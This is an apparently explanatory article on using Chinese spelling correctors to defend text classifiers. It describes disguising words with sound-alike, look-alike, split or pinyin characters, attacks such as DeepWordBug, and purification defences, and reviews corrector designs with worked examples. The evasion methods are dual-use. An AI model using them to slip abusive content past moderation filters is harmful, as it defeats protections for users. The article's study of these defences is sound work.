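# Chinese spelling correction as a defence for text classifiers

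## Chinese characters, text classifiers and the idea of correcting input first

Chinese spelling correction is the task of finding wrong characters in a Chinese sentence and replacing them with the right ones. Programs that do this, called correctors, are used in search engines, online shops and the marking of school essays. They may also help defend text classifiers, models that many websites use to label messages as, for example, "abusive" or "harmless". People who want to get past a classifier replace a few characters with others that sound or look alike. A human reader still understands the message, but the classifier often mislabels it. If a corrector first restores the original characters, the classifier receives ordinary text and has a fair chance of labelling it correctly.

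The sentence 远离赌博 (*yuǎnlí dǔbó*) means "keep away from gambling". Someone who wants to hide its topic from a filter can write 远离堵搏 instead, which sounds exactly the same and looks nearly the same. This replaces the word for gambling with a character meaning "block" and one meaning "fight".

### Characters, words and typing errors

Chinese text has no spaces between words. A character stands for one syllable and usually for one unit of meaning, according to *SUBTLEX-CH*, a database of word frequencies from film subtitles. In the *Hong Kong Corpus of Chinese Sentence and Passage Reading*, 46.3% of the 10,117 words of running text have one character and 50.4% have two, so changing a single character usually changes half a word or all of it.

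The missing spaces also rule out the simplest kind of spell checking. An English checker can look up the letters between two spaces in a dictionary and find no entry for "gambilng". But 堵 and 搏 are both common, correctly formed characters that are wrong only in this context, so a program has to consider the whole sentence to detect the error.

Many characters share a sound, because Mandarin has far fewer syllables than characters. Many also share part of their shape. About 96% of characters are compounds of at least two components, according to *Lexical Orthographic Knowledge Mediates the Relationship Between Character Reading and Reading Comprehension*, a study of people learning Chinese as a second language. One component often gives a clue to the pronunciation, so a substitute can match the original in both sound and shape. For example, 赌 consists of 贝 and 者, and 堵 of 土 and 者. Similarly,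 博 and 搏 have the same right-hand side.

Accidental errors also involve characters that sound or look alike. Most people type Chinese through pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters. They enter *dubo*, for example, and pick the characters from a list, so a careless pick gives a wrong character with the right sound. Speech recognition also produces sound-alike errors, while software that reads characters from images tends to confuse similar shapes. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites an older count in which 83% of errors involved a similar sound and 48% a similar shape. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) reports that 35% of errors in the same count involved both, which leaves 13% that involved shape alone.

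### Why the reader copes and the classifier does not

Psychologists have measured how easily people read past wrong characters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, tracked the eye movements of 32 young adults, who did not know that some sentences would contain errors. The word 项链, "necklace", began with a character of similar shape in some sentences (顶链) and with one of the same sound but a different shape in others (像链). Participants answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly, but that figure pools sentences with and without errors, so it is only a rough sign of how well they understood the sentences with errors. The errors did slow reading, and the sound-alikes disrupted it more than the look-alikes did. A substitute like 堵, which keeps the sound and much of the shape, should disrupt reading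 less than either.

A classifier has much less information to work with. Chinese language models typically treat each character as an indivisible token, as Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*. Each character in the model's vocabulary has a number, which selects a vector, a list of values learned from the contexts in which the character occurs. Suppose 赌 is number 5,001 and 堵 is number 1,832. Those numbers don't show that the characters sound alike or that both contain 者. The classifier receives a vector for 堵 that was learned from phrases such as 堵车, "traffic jam". One solution, which Si and colleagues proposed, is to build the tokens from pinyin so that characters with the same sound produce the same input.

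Larger tokens do not necessarily help. Some models store frequent words whole, and *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizer choice affects language models, found such tokenizers more vulnerable to noise, since one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. If 赌博 is a single token, 堵搏 is encoded as two other tokens rather than as a slightly altered version of it.

The classifier can still avoid this mistake. Models use context, and one trained on enough examples of 堵搏 can learn it as another spelling of 赌博. But training on disguised text has drawbacks. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on only ten disguised toxic sentences. Its detection rate on two kinds of disguise rose from under 60% to over 98%, but the share of normal text it flagged as toxic also rose, from 2% to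 more than 30%. Native speakers who checked its answers concluded that it still did not understand the disguised text. Correcting the input first is attractive partly because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

### Ways of disguising a word

Swapping in a similar character is one of several ways to disguise a word. The table shows six of them applied to 赌博. The last column gives average readability scores from Yang and colleagues, who had four native speakers rate automatically disguised sentences from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (fully readable).

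| Kind of change | 赌博 becomes | Same length? | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike character | 赌伯 | Yes, as a rule | 4.2 |
| Look-alike character | 赌傅 | Yes | 3.7 |
| Simplified to traditional character | 賭博 | Yes | 4.5 |
| Pinyin spelling | dubo | No | 4.4 |
| Splitting a character into its parts | 贝者博 | No | 3.5 |
| Inserted symbol | 赌·博 | No | not rated |

The running example, 堵搏, belongs in both of the first two rows. The scores are somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues discarded sentences that scored below 3. Sound-alikes scored higher than look-alikes, the reverse of the order in the eye-tracking study. The two results need not conflict, because a rater has time to sound out a strange phrase, whereas eye movements reflect the first fraction of a second. Some of Yang and colleagues' look-alikes were also missing a whole component, such as 也 for 池 ("pond").

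Splitting a character works best when its parts already stand side by side. For example, 好 ("good") becomes 女子, which looks much like the original. *MTTM* (2023), a method for testing content filters, also splits characters with stacked parts, such as 忘 ("forget"), which becomes 亡心. To recognise these, the reader has to reassemble the character mentally.

Real users seem to favour sound-alike substitutions when they disguise messages. In a pilot study, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports 36.4% for sound-alike substitutions, 15.7% for abbreviations and 6.6% for splitting words. One of its sound-alike examples replaces the two characters 这样 ("like this") with the single character 酱 ("sauce"). The first row of the table includes "as a rule" because of cases like this.

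### The correction task and the pipeline

Length matters because of how researchers define the task. Liu and colleagues define the input as a sentence of *n* characters, x = x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, some of which may be wrong. The output is a sentence of exactly *n* characters, each the corrector's prediction for that position. The corrector should copy xᵢ if it is right and replace it if it is wrong, without ever adding or deleting characters.

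A corrector in this strict sense can turn 堵搏 back into 赌博, but *dubo*, 贝者博 and 赌·博 change the length of the text and need another step first. Traditional characters keep the length the same, but a simple conversion table handles most of them without a model.

The defence has two steps. Write x for the incoming text, c for the corrector and f for the classifier:

x → c(x) → f(c(x))

With x = 远离堵搏, a good corrector gives c(x) = 远离赌博, and the classifier f then labels the corrected text. If *y* is the right label, the defence succeeds when f(c(x)) = y. *TextShelter* (2025), a pipeline for English, states its goal in the same form. It also has separate modules for different kinds of change: one for look-alike symbols, one for spelling, and one that undoes swapped synonyms by translating the text into another language and back.

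Perfect correction is neither necessary nor sufficient for f(c(x)) = y. Restoring only one character, giving 远离赌搏, may be enough for the classifier to get the label right. Even a perfect correction does not meet the condition if the classifier mislabels the original sentence.

The corrector can leave a wrong character as it is (under-correction), replace it with another wrong one (miscorrection), or change a character that was right (over-correction). Over-correction matters because nobody knows in advance which messages contain a disguise, so every message has to pass through c, and most contain none. For example, a corrector that changed 堵车, "traffic jam", to 赌车 would put the character for gambling into a harmless message about traffic.

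### Where the idea came from

Input purification is the general name for removing an attacker's changes before the classifier receives the text. An early test on English text appeared in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), whose main subject was an attack called DeepWordBug. The attack estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's decision, using only the classifier's outputs. It then misspells the most important words, with a limit on the total number of letter edits (30 in this test). The classifier was a word-level network that sorted news stories into four classes. It replaced every word outside its fixed dictionary with the same "unknown" token, so a single wrong letter was enough to make a word unrecognisable to it.

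Gao and colleagues then used an ordinary Python autocorrection package to correct the input before it reached the classifier. Accuracy without an attack was 88.45%. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the lost accuracy this restored.

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | After autocorrection | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 14.77% | 77.34% | 85% |
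| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% | 82% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% | 65% |
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% | 92% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% | 56% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% | 26% |

The six edits were about equally harmful before correction, but their effects differed widely after it. An inserted letter leaves all the original letters in place, while two deletions remove evidence that the autocorrector needs, so accuracy stays not far above the 25% of a random guess. Gao and colleagues tested a transfer attack, in which they made the misspellings against the undefended classifier and added the autocorrector only afterwards. An attacker who knew about the autocorrector could have chosen the double deletion.

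Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, replaced the off-the-shelf tool with a trained word recogniser. It received each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered bag of the letters in between, and learned to predict the intended words in deliberately corrupted film reviews. Because the recogniser was separate from the classifier, it could serve several classifiers and learn from unlabelled text.

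The target was BERT, a widely used language model, fine-tuned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One well-chosen letter edit per sentence cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Training the classifier on attacked examples raised accuracy only to 47.0%. A freely available spell checker raised it to 67.0%, and the best version of the word recogniser raised it to 75.0%.

That best version recognised words less accurately than another version did. The versions differed in how they handled words they could not identify. One consulted a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary and got 6.9% of words wrong. Another substituted the neutral word "a" and got 10.6% wrong, yet it protected the classifier better, by 75.0% to 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explained this with a quantity they named sensitivity, which is the number of distinct outputs that the recogniser passes to the classifier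 when given many misspelled variants of a sentence, as a share of those variants. An attacker who can try many variants gains from every additional distinct output. Substituting "a" for every unidentified word kept sensitivity low.

However, on a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the neutral-word version lowered accuracy on unattacked text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelled names. This kind of over-correction is also a risk for a Chinese filter.

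Later work moved away from spelling. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) adapted a defence from image recognition that adds random noise to a suspect picture and has a generative model clean it up. Their version for text masks random words, inserts some extra masks, and has BERT fill them all in. It repeats this several times and averages the classifier's scores for the resulting copies. They tested it against attacks that swap words for near-synonyms. On film reviews, one such attack with 12 candidate replacements per word cut BERT's accuracy to 20.4%; with purification, it was 81.5%. With 50 candidates, the figures were 2.8% and 51.0%.

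*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) also tests masking and refilling against misspellings. Under the DeepWordBug attack, accuracy on news stories was 37.1% without a defence. Averaging the scores of the refilled copies raised it to 68.9%, and giving each copy one vote and reporting only the winning label raised it to 87.8%. The masking was the same in both cases, so much of the difference probably comes from hiding the scores that the attack uses to find its next edit, rather than from cleaning the text.

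A large language model can also rewrite the whole message. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to do this and reported 81.3% accuracy on attacked news stories, up from 19.4%. But their main prompt included the correct label, and a defender who had that label would not need a classifier. Accuracy was 78% without the instruction to aim for that label, and 52.7% with a plain request to paraphrase.

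Masking disguised Chinese characters removes the best clue to the intended word, because the wrong characters sound and look like the right ones. Masking the last two characters of 远离堵搏, for example, leaves "keep away from" and a gap that "drugs" or "danger" would fill as well as "gambling". Spelling correctors keep that clue and weigh how well a candidate character fits the context against how closely it resembles the written one. They often use a confusion set, which lists the characters that sound or look like each character.

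Spelling correctors, however, learn which characters resemble each other from accidental errors or imitations of them. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 0.95 errors per sentence of 31 characters in SIGHAN15, a standard collection of sentences by learners of Chinese, or about 3% of characters. Yang and colleagues changed 28% of characters on average in their disguised sentences. In 远离堵搏, two of the four characters are changed, so neither half of the disguised word is left to help identify the other. Accidental errors also fall more or less anywhere, whereas a person trying to get past a filter alters the words that decide the label and can try another spelling if the first one fails. A corrector's record on ordinary typos therefore doesn't establish how well it will do against such a person, especially one who knows the corrector is there.

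## How a Chinese spelling corrector is trained and chooses a character

To turn 远离堵搏 back into 远离赌博, a corrector has to learn which characters make sense in a given sentence and which characters people write in place of others. It can learn what makes sense from ordinary text, which is plentiful, but it needs examples of errors to learn the substitutions. Real errors are so scarce that researchers generate most of the examples themselves.

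### Confusion sets

Wu, Liu and Lee (2013), in *Chinese Spelling Check Evaluation at SIGHAN Bake-off 2013*, gave the teams in a competition they organised a confusion set of characters with the same pronunciation, a similar pronunciation or a similar shape. Its list of characters shaped like 可, for example, includes 何, 河, 柯 and 奇, which all contain 可. By the same method, the entry for 赌 would include 堵 and 睹. The entry for 博 would include 搏, along with 伯 and 驳 for sound and 傅 and 缚 for shape.

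A pronunciation dictionary is enough to find exact sound-alikes, but near matches need a rule. In *Improving Chinese Spelling Check by Character Pronunciation Prediction*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) split each syllable into its opening consonant, the remaining sounds and the tone. 高 (*gāo*) and 告 (*gào*) match in two of these three parts. Finding characters with similar shapes is harder and requires either a breakdown of every character into components or a record of which characters image-recognition software mixes up.

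No confusion set is complete. The 2013 set has entries for about 5,000 characters, while the vocabulary of a typical Chinese BERT has more than 20,000, according to *SpellGCN* (2020). Li and colleagues merged three public sets, then kept only the pairs in which both characters were among the 40% most frequent in Chinese Wikipedia. That makes sense for typos, since people rarely type an obscure character by accident, but someone disguising a word can choose one deliberately.

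### The SIGHAN data

SIGHAN, a research group for Chinese language processing, hosted spelling competitions in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Researchers still train and test correctors on the competition texts.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Native speakers aged 13 to 14 | Foreign learners | Foreign learners |
| Training material | 700 samples, half with errors | 1,301 essays, 5,284 errors | 970 essays, 3,143 errors |
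| Test material | 1,000 texts for detection, 1,000 for correction | 1,062 passages | 1,100 passages |
| Share of test texts with errors | 30% and 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Average length in characters | 69 and 74 | 50 | 31 |
| Errors per faulty test text | 1.25 and 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.30 |

The later texts come from a computer-based exam in Taiwan, described in *Overview of SIGHAN 2014 Bake-off for Chinese Spelling Check* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2014) and *Introduction to SIGHAN 2015 Bake-off for Chinese Spelling Check* (Tseng, Lee and colleagues, 2015). The last two figures for 2015 are based on the character and error counts in *spell correction*, an online guide to the benchmarks. Tseng and colleagues confirm that native speakers wrote the 2013 essays, although some later papers attribute all three sets to foreign learners.

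These texts are tidier than real writing. The organisers of the 2013 competition deleted most of the error-free sentences, dropped disputed cases and corrected the grammar, leaving wrong characters as the only faults. Errors are therefore more frequent than in the original essays, but the text around each one is unusually clean. All three sets use traditional characters, which researchers usually convert to simplified ones before training.

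The same errors also recur. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Masked Language Modeling for Chinese Spelling Correction*, counted only 370 distinct pairs of wrong and right characters in the 2015 test set, nearly 70% of which occur in the training set. A corrector can therefore score well by memorising pairs. To make memorising less effective, Wu and colleagues compiled LEMON, a test collection of more than 22,000 sentences from native speakers' everyday writing in seven fields, with 7,627 distinct pairs.

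### Manufactured errors

Together, the three SIGHAN training sets contain fewer than 6,500 sentences, far too few to show a network every likely confusion. Recognition software can generate more examples by misidentifying some characters in a known text, which supplies the correct answer for each error. The most widely used corpus of this kind, Wang271K, dates from 2018. *AxBERT* (2025) describes how image recognition produced its look-alike errors and speech recognition its sound-alike ones. Wang271K has 271,329 sentences, which average 43 characters and 1.4 errors each, an error rate close to SIGHAN's.

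The other way is to swap characters directly. To train their corrector, SCOPE, Li and colleagues took a million Wikipedia articles, treated every paragraph as correct, and picked 15% of the characters at random. They replaced 80% of the picked characters with an entry from the confusion set and 10% with a random character, and left 10% unchanged. A paragraph of 200 characters would then contain 24 plausible errors and 3 random ones. BERT's original training used the same proportions, but its main replacement was a blank instead of a similar character.

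Other teams generate training errors differently. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT*, corrupted 15% of the characters in five million news headlines, using characters that sound alike for 80% of the replacements and random characters for the rest. Wu and colleagues made 34 million sentence pairs by replacing one randomly chosen character in each sentence. Of the replacements, 40% had the same sound as the original character, 30% had a similar sound, 20% had a similar shape and 10% were random.

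These recipes rarely produce anything like 堵搏. SCOPE's recipe gives each character a 12% chance of being replaced with one from its confusion set, so both characters of 赌博 change about 1.4% of the time. If each character's confusion set has ten entries, 堵搏 appears about once in 7,000 occurrences of the word. A recipe that replaces only one character per sentence never produces it.

### The language model and the error model

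Suppose that a corrector receives a sentence x and considers a possible correction y. Bayes' rule gives the probability that y is what the writer meant:

P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × P(x | y)

The first factor, P(y), is the language model, which gives how likely anyone is to write y. The second, P(x | y), is the error model, which gives how likely someone who meant y is to write x. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The full formula also divides by P(x), but P(x) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. Wu and colleagues trace this way of combining the two models to a 1990 English spelling program.

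Many correctors apply the rule to one position at a time. Write xᵢ for the character at position i, yᵢ for the candidate and x₋ᵢ for all the other characters in the sentence. Then

P(yᵢ | x) ∝ P(yᵢ | x₋ᵢ) × P(xᵢ | yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ means the other characters as typed, including any that are wrong. This matters much more when a four-character sentence has two typos than when a long sentence has one.

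*A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small error model. It sorts every pair of written and intended characters into five types and counts how often each type occurs in a sample of 2,000 synthetic training sentences. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how many times more plausible the new character must be in context before the corrector makes the change.

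| Written character compared with the intended one | Probability | Required advantage in context |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.962 | none |
| Same pinyin | 0.023 | 42 times |
| Similar pinyin | 0.008 | 120 times |
| Similar shape | 0.004 | 240 times |
| Unrelated | 0.003 | 320 times |

The large value for "identical" protects correct text. A character that is unusual in its context stays if a replacement is only ten or twenty times more plausible.

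### How fine-tuning distorts the balance

Most recent correctors fine-tune BERT on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. The network learns the error model and the language model together, with no clear boundary between them. Wu and colleagues found that it learns the error model too well and the language model too poorly, because memorising a few hundred common error pairs is easier than learning to judge context.

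Wu and colleagues split the errors in the SIGHAN 2015 test set by whether the same pair of characters had occurred in training. A fine-tuned BERT had an F1 score of 64.1 on the familiar pairs and 6.3 on the unfamiliar ones. When they blanked out the wrong characters and had an ordinary BERT, without fine-tuning, fill the gaps, it scored 45.6 on the unfamiliar pairs. This test was easier because the blanks showed where the errors were, but the result showed that the context often contained enough information to correct them.

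The model's top candidates show the same imbalance. In 吴阿姨年级大了, the writer meant that Aunt Wu is getting old but wrote 年级 (school grade) instead of 年纪 (age). The fine-tuned model correctly ranked 纪 first, but its next four choices were 级, 机, 轻 and 青, mostly characters that sound like the written one, whether or not they suit the sentence. A better-trained model's top five included 龄, 岁 and 代, which all follow 年 in words for an age or period.

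The better training method masked 20% of the correct characters during fine-tuning by replacing them with a special blank symbol. The error model can't use a blank, so the network has to predict the masked character from its context alone. The wrong characters stay visible, so the error model keeps all its training data. On legal texts from ECSpell, another test collection, this raised the F1 score on unfamiliar pairs from 10.0 to 65.9. Masking 5% of the correct characters raised it to 47.7, and masking 50% raised it to 60.7. The score was probably lower at 50% than at 20% because too little context was left.

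The result depends on what replaces the original character. When Wu and colleagues used BERT's symbol for unknown characters as the blank, scores fell below those of ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because the model had learned that any unknown character was likely to be an error. Swapping in characters from a confusion set at this stage also lowered the F1 score on SIGHAN 2015, to 69.1, compared with 72.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 77.9 with masking. The swaps include many mistakes that people don't make, and the corrector starts to change too many characters. A separate study, *Mask the Correct Tokens* (2022), also found that masking correct characters helped, raising BERT's correction score by 2.3 to 4.1 points on two SIGHAN sets.

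Masking only partly solves the problem for disguised text. It trains a model to cope with a missing neighbouring character, but in 远离堵搏 the neighbouring character is present and misleading.

### From counting phrases to tagging characters

The early correctors kept the two models apart. Most entrants in the SIGHAN competitions used n-gram models, which estimate how likely a character is from the one or two before it by counting sequences in a large corpus. The open-source toolkit Pycorrector includes a corrector of this kind. Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

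1. Flag the places where the n-gram model gives the text an unusually low probability. In 远离堵搏, the sequence 堵搏 would stand out because it almost never occurs.
2. Look up replacements for the flagged characters in a confusion set.
3. Put each replacement into the sentence, score the result with the n-gram model and keep the best version.

If the program tries one replacement at a time, it leaves 堵搏 uncorrected, because 赌搏 and 堵博 are about as rare as the original. To reach 赌博, it has to replace both characters together, and with ten candidates for each character there are already 120 ways to change one or both.

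BERT let correctors use the whole sentence as context. A BERT tagger turns each typed character into a vector that also reflects the characters on both sides. A final layer converts the vector into a probability for every character in the vocabulary, and the tagger outputs the most probable one. It does this for all positions in parallel, so it is fast and the output always has the same length as the input. But it chooses each character separately, without checking whether the chosen characters form a sensible sentence.

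Zhang and colleagues noticed that such taggers are also too inclined to copy the input. They put a smaller network in front of BERT to estimate the probability pᵢ that each character is wrong. Their corrector, Soft-Masked BERT, then blends the character's vector eᵢ with the vector of the blank symbol:

eᵢ′ = pᵢ × e_blank + (1 − pᵢ) × eᵢ

If the detector gives 堵 a 90% chance of being wrong, BERT receives a vector that is 90% blank and 10% 堵. This reduces a suspicious character's influence on its neighbours, which is useful when two errors are adjacent. Soft-Masked BERT also adds the original vector eᵢ back just before the final choice, which keeps the clue to the word's sound that complete blanking would remove. Training penalises mistakes in both detection and correction, so the two networks learn together.

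SpellGCN builds the confusion set into the network. It links characters that sound alike in one graph and characters that look alike in another. A graph network then mixes each character's vector with those of its neighbours. The tagger's final layer uses the resulting vectors, instead of its usual ones, to recognise characters. Since 赌 and 堵 are neighbours in both graphs, their vectors move closer together, so 赌 also gets a reasonable score where 堵 is typed. Characters without an entry in the confusion set keep their ordinary vectors.

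SCOPE teaches pronunciation through an extra exercise. Its encoder, ChineseBERT, receives the pinyin and an image-like representation of each character as well as its identity. During training, one output layer predicts the correct character, and a second predicts the consonant, remaining sounds and tone of that character. The second exercise counts for more when the wrong and right characters sound alike. If s is the similarity of their learned pronunciation vectors, its weight is

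w = e^(−(s − 1)²)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.37 when s is zero. The pair 堵 and 赌 would therefore have a weight near 1. After training, SCOPE uses only the layer that predicts characters.

SCOPE also processes each sentence twice. The second pass may change only the positions where the first pass made a correction and those directly beside them. If both passes change the same position, SCOPE restores the original character. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the first pass changed 户秃, a garbled version of 糊涂 ("muddled"), to 户涂, which gave the second pass enough context to correct the other character. The second pass is meant to help with adjacent errors like those in 堵搏, but the first pass has to fix one of them.

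ReLM, from 2024, rewrites the sentence instead of labelling its characters. The input is the typed sentence followed by one blank per character, which keeps the output at the right length. A BERT-type network fills the blanks with a corrected version. This is meant to make the network restate the meaning of the whole sentence, as a language model would, rather than convert one character into another.

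### Scoring with a large language model

Zhou and colleagues returned to two separate models in their method, Simple-CSC. One is a large language model with no training in correction, which only estimates how likely each possible continuation is. It receives neither the typed sentence nor an instruction to correct anything. The other is the small error model from the table above, which compares each continuation with what the user typed.

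Simple-CSC builds the output from left to right. At each step it adds the logarithms of the two probabilities to the score of each partial sentence and keeps the eight best, a procedure called beam search. It uses the corrected text so far as context for each new character, whereas a tagger uses the typed text.

The search tended to favour sequences of single characters over the longer tokens that hold common words and phrases. For example, when correcting 师公单位, a sound-alike error for 施工单位 ("construction unit"), the correct first character, 施, dropped out of the eight best candidates. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 2.5 for each character after the first in a token.

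The second adjustment gives the typed characters more weight when the language model is uncertain about the next token. After "Xiaoming wants to go to", the model gave the famous city 苏州 a probability of 0.0039 and the lesser-known 宿州 about 0.000003. Both names are pronounced Suzhou, but with different tones. The ratio of 1,300 outweighed the penalty for substituting a similar-sounding character, so the method wrongly changed 宿州 to 苏州. Zhou and colleagues now multiply the error model's contribution, together with the length bonus, by 1 + H, where H measures the language model's uncertainty about the next token from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain).

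### Working through 远离堵搏

The running example shows how tagging characters differs from scoring a sentence. At the third position, a tagger chooses between 赌 and the typed 堵. The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration, and each score is the language-model probability times the error-model probability.

| Typed sentence | Is 堵 for 赌 in the training errors? | Score of 赌 | Score of 堵 | Result |
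|---|---|---|---|---|
| 远离堵博 | Yes | 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 | 0.0001 × 0.96 = 0.000096 | Corrected |
| 远离堵搏 | Yes | 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 | 0.0002 × 0.96 = 0.00019 | Left wrong |
| 远离堵博 | No | 0.6 × 0.0005 = 0.0003 | 0.0001 × 0.96 = 0.000096 | Corrected |
| 远离堵搏 | No | 0.005 × 0.0005 = 0.0000025 | 0.0002 × 0.96 = 0.00019 | Left wrong |

When 堵 is the only error, the 博 that follows makes 赌 by far the most likely character, and the correction succeeds even if the pair 堵/赌 is absent from the training errors. If 博 is also changed to 搏, the probability of 赌 before it falls from 0.6 to 0.005, because 搏 occurs in words such as 拼搏 ("strive") and 脉搏 ("pulse"). The tagger then keeps 堵 by a margin of about two to one, or 77 to one if the pair is absent from the training errors.

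The fourth position has the same problem. After 远离堵, the most natural next character is 车, giving "keep away from traffic jams". The correct 博 looks unlikely because 堵 is wrong, just as 赌 looked unlikely because 搏 is wrong. A second pass doesn't help if the first changed neither character.

A method that scores whole sentences can compare 堵搏 with 赌博 directly. The table's language-model probabilities are again invented, and cover the last two characters after 远离. The error-model figures come from Simple-CSC, without its two adjustments.

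| Output | Language model | Error model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 远离堵搏 (no change) | 10⁻⁹ | 0.962 × 0.962 = 0.93 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 远离赌搏 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.023 × 0.962 = 0.022 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 远离堵博 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.962 × 0.023 = 0.022 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 远离赌博 ("gambling") | 0.02 | 0.023 × 0.023 = 0.00053 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 远离危险 ("danger") | 0.05 | 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The correct sentence is favoured over the typed one by about 11,000 to one. "Keep away from danger" is the more common phrase, but the error model rules it out because it sounds nothing like the input. The two half-corrected versions score either slightly better than the original or worse, so it helps to consider the word as a whole.

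The error model still makes the correction harder than it should be, because it multiplies the penalties for the two swaps (42 × 42, or about 1,750) as though they were unrelated slips. Someone who disguises one character of a word is quite likely to disguise the next. Here the language model's probability easily outweighs the penalty because "keep away from gambling" is a common phrase. If the intended phrase had a probability of only one in a million, its product would be 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the corrector would keep the disguised version.

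### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Small taggers learn the errors of a particular field well, and large language models are better judges of a whole sentence. Qiao, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check*, combine them by adding a third term to Simple-CSC's score:

score = log P_large(y) + log P_error(x | y) + log P_small(y | x)

Only the small model, a fine-tuned BERT or ReLM, needs training for a new field, which takes much less computation than training the large model. In the full version, the last two terms have adjustable weights, and both count for more when the large model's predictions are uncertain.

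One of their examples resembles 堵搏. A learner wrote "dumplings (水饺) and fresh air are both important" but meant "sleep" (睡觉). Both characters are wrong, and together they form a real word. ReLM corrected only the second, giving the meaningless 水觉, and the large model left the sentence unchanged. The combination produced 睡觉. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the lower weight they give the error model, which gives the language models more influence over the choice.

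The combination can also go wrong because a fine-tuned tagger has its own error model, so the mixture penalises each change twice. If the small model's odds for the typed character are 77 to one at both positions, as in the last row of the tagger table, its combined odds for 堵搏 are about 5,900 to one. With equal weights, the large model's 11,000-to-one advantage for 赌博 then shrinks to about two to one.

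Another extension, *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), allows the correction to differ in length from the typed sentence. It replaces the character-by-character comparison in Simple-CSC with an edit distance, which also allows insertions and deletions. It adds a second estimate from the same language model, which this time is given the typed sentence and an instruction to correct it. The penalty is 3.75 for a swap between characters with the same pinyin, 5.40 for a swap between similar shapes, 8.50 for an insertion and 9.00 for a deletion. The penalties are logarithmic, so for each extra point the context must favour the change about 2.7 times more strongly.

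The penalty for restoring 赌博 varies widely with the disguise. Correcting 堵搏 takes two sound-alike swaps, for a penalty of 7.5. Removing the dot from 赌·博 carries a penalty of 9. Correcting 贝者博 takes a deletion and a swap, for a total of 14.4 if the program recognises 者 as a look-alike of 赌. Converting *dubo* would mean deleting four letters and inserting two characters, for a penalty of 53. Hardly any context could justify that, so pinyin spellings still need a separate step.

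Other developers do train the large model. C-LLM (2024) fine-tunes a model that processes text character by character, which makes it easier to keep input and output aligned. *CSRP* (Tian, Zhou and Lan, 2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to correct spelling and grammar. It first continues the model's general training on 5.9 million texts, a fifth of them related to correction. It then fine-tunes the model on 269,000 examples, each with a written explanation that locates and classifies the error before the correction appears. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards useful changes and penalises needless ones.

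The reward for a faulty sentence depends on how much closer the output is to the right answer and how many edits it took. For 远离堵搏, a full correction scores 10 points, and fixing only one character scores 4.5. Leaving the sentence unchanged scores −3, as does changing it to "keep away from danger". If the original sentence was correct, leaving it unchanged scores 2 and any edit scores −2.

Tian and colleagues used another language model, Qwen-Plus, to write the explanations for their training examples. Its safety rules made it refuse some sentences with sensitive content, which removed a few thousand examples at most from the training data. The loss was small, but the missing examples were the kind of text that a moderation filter has to handle.

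### What the designs take for granted

The equal-length rule applies to all these correctors except the edit-distance method and models that write freely. It is a simplification even for ordinary mistakes. In three recent correction competitions, according to Zhou and colleagues' 2025 paper, wrong characters made up between 66% and 82% of character errors, and the rest were missing or extra characters.

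The correctors also rely on errors being rare. Li and colleagues introduced SCOPE's second pass partly because correctors based on BERT tend to do badly on texts with several errors. Simple-CSC's error model assumes that 96% of characters are correct, which is about right for typing but far too high for a short message with a disguised keyword.

Finally, a corrector can restore a word only if its language model has learned it and gives it a high probability in the sentence. Wu and colleagues' masked model failed to restore 洛汀新, the Chinese name of the blood-pressure drug Lotensin, from the sound-alike 洛听新. It also changed 化妆品 ("cosmetics") to the non-word 化浴品, because 浴 means "bathe" and a later part of the sentence was about keeping the skin clean. A new nickname for a gambling site would be as unfamiliar to such a model as the drug's name, so the model would probably fail to correct a disguised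 version of it.

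## How well correctors restore natural typos and deliberate substitutions

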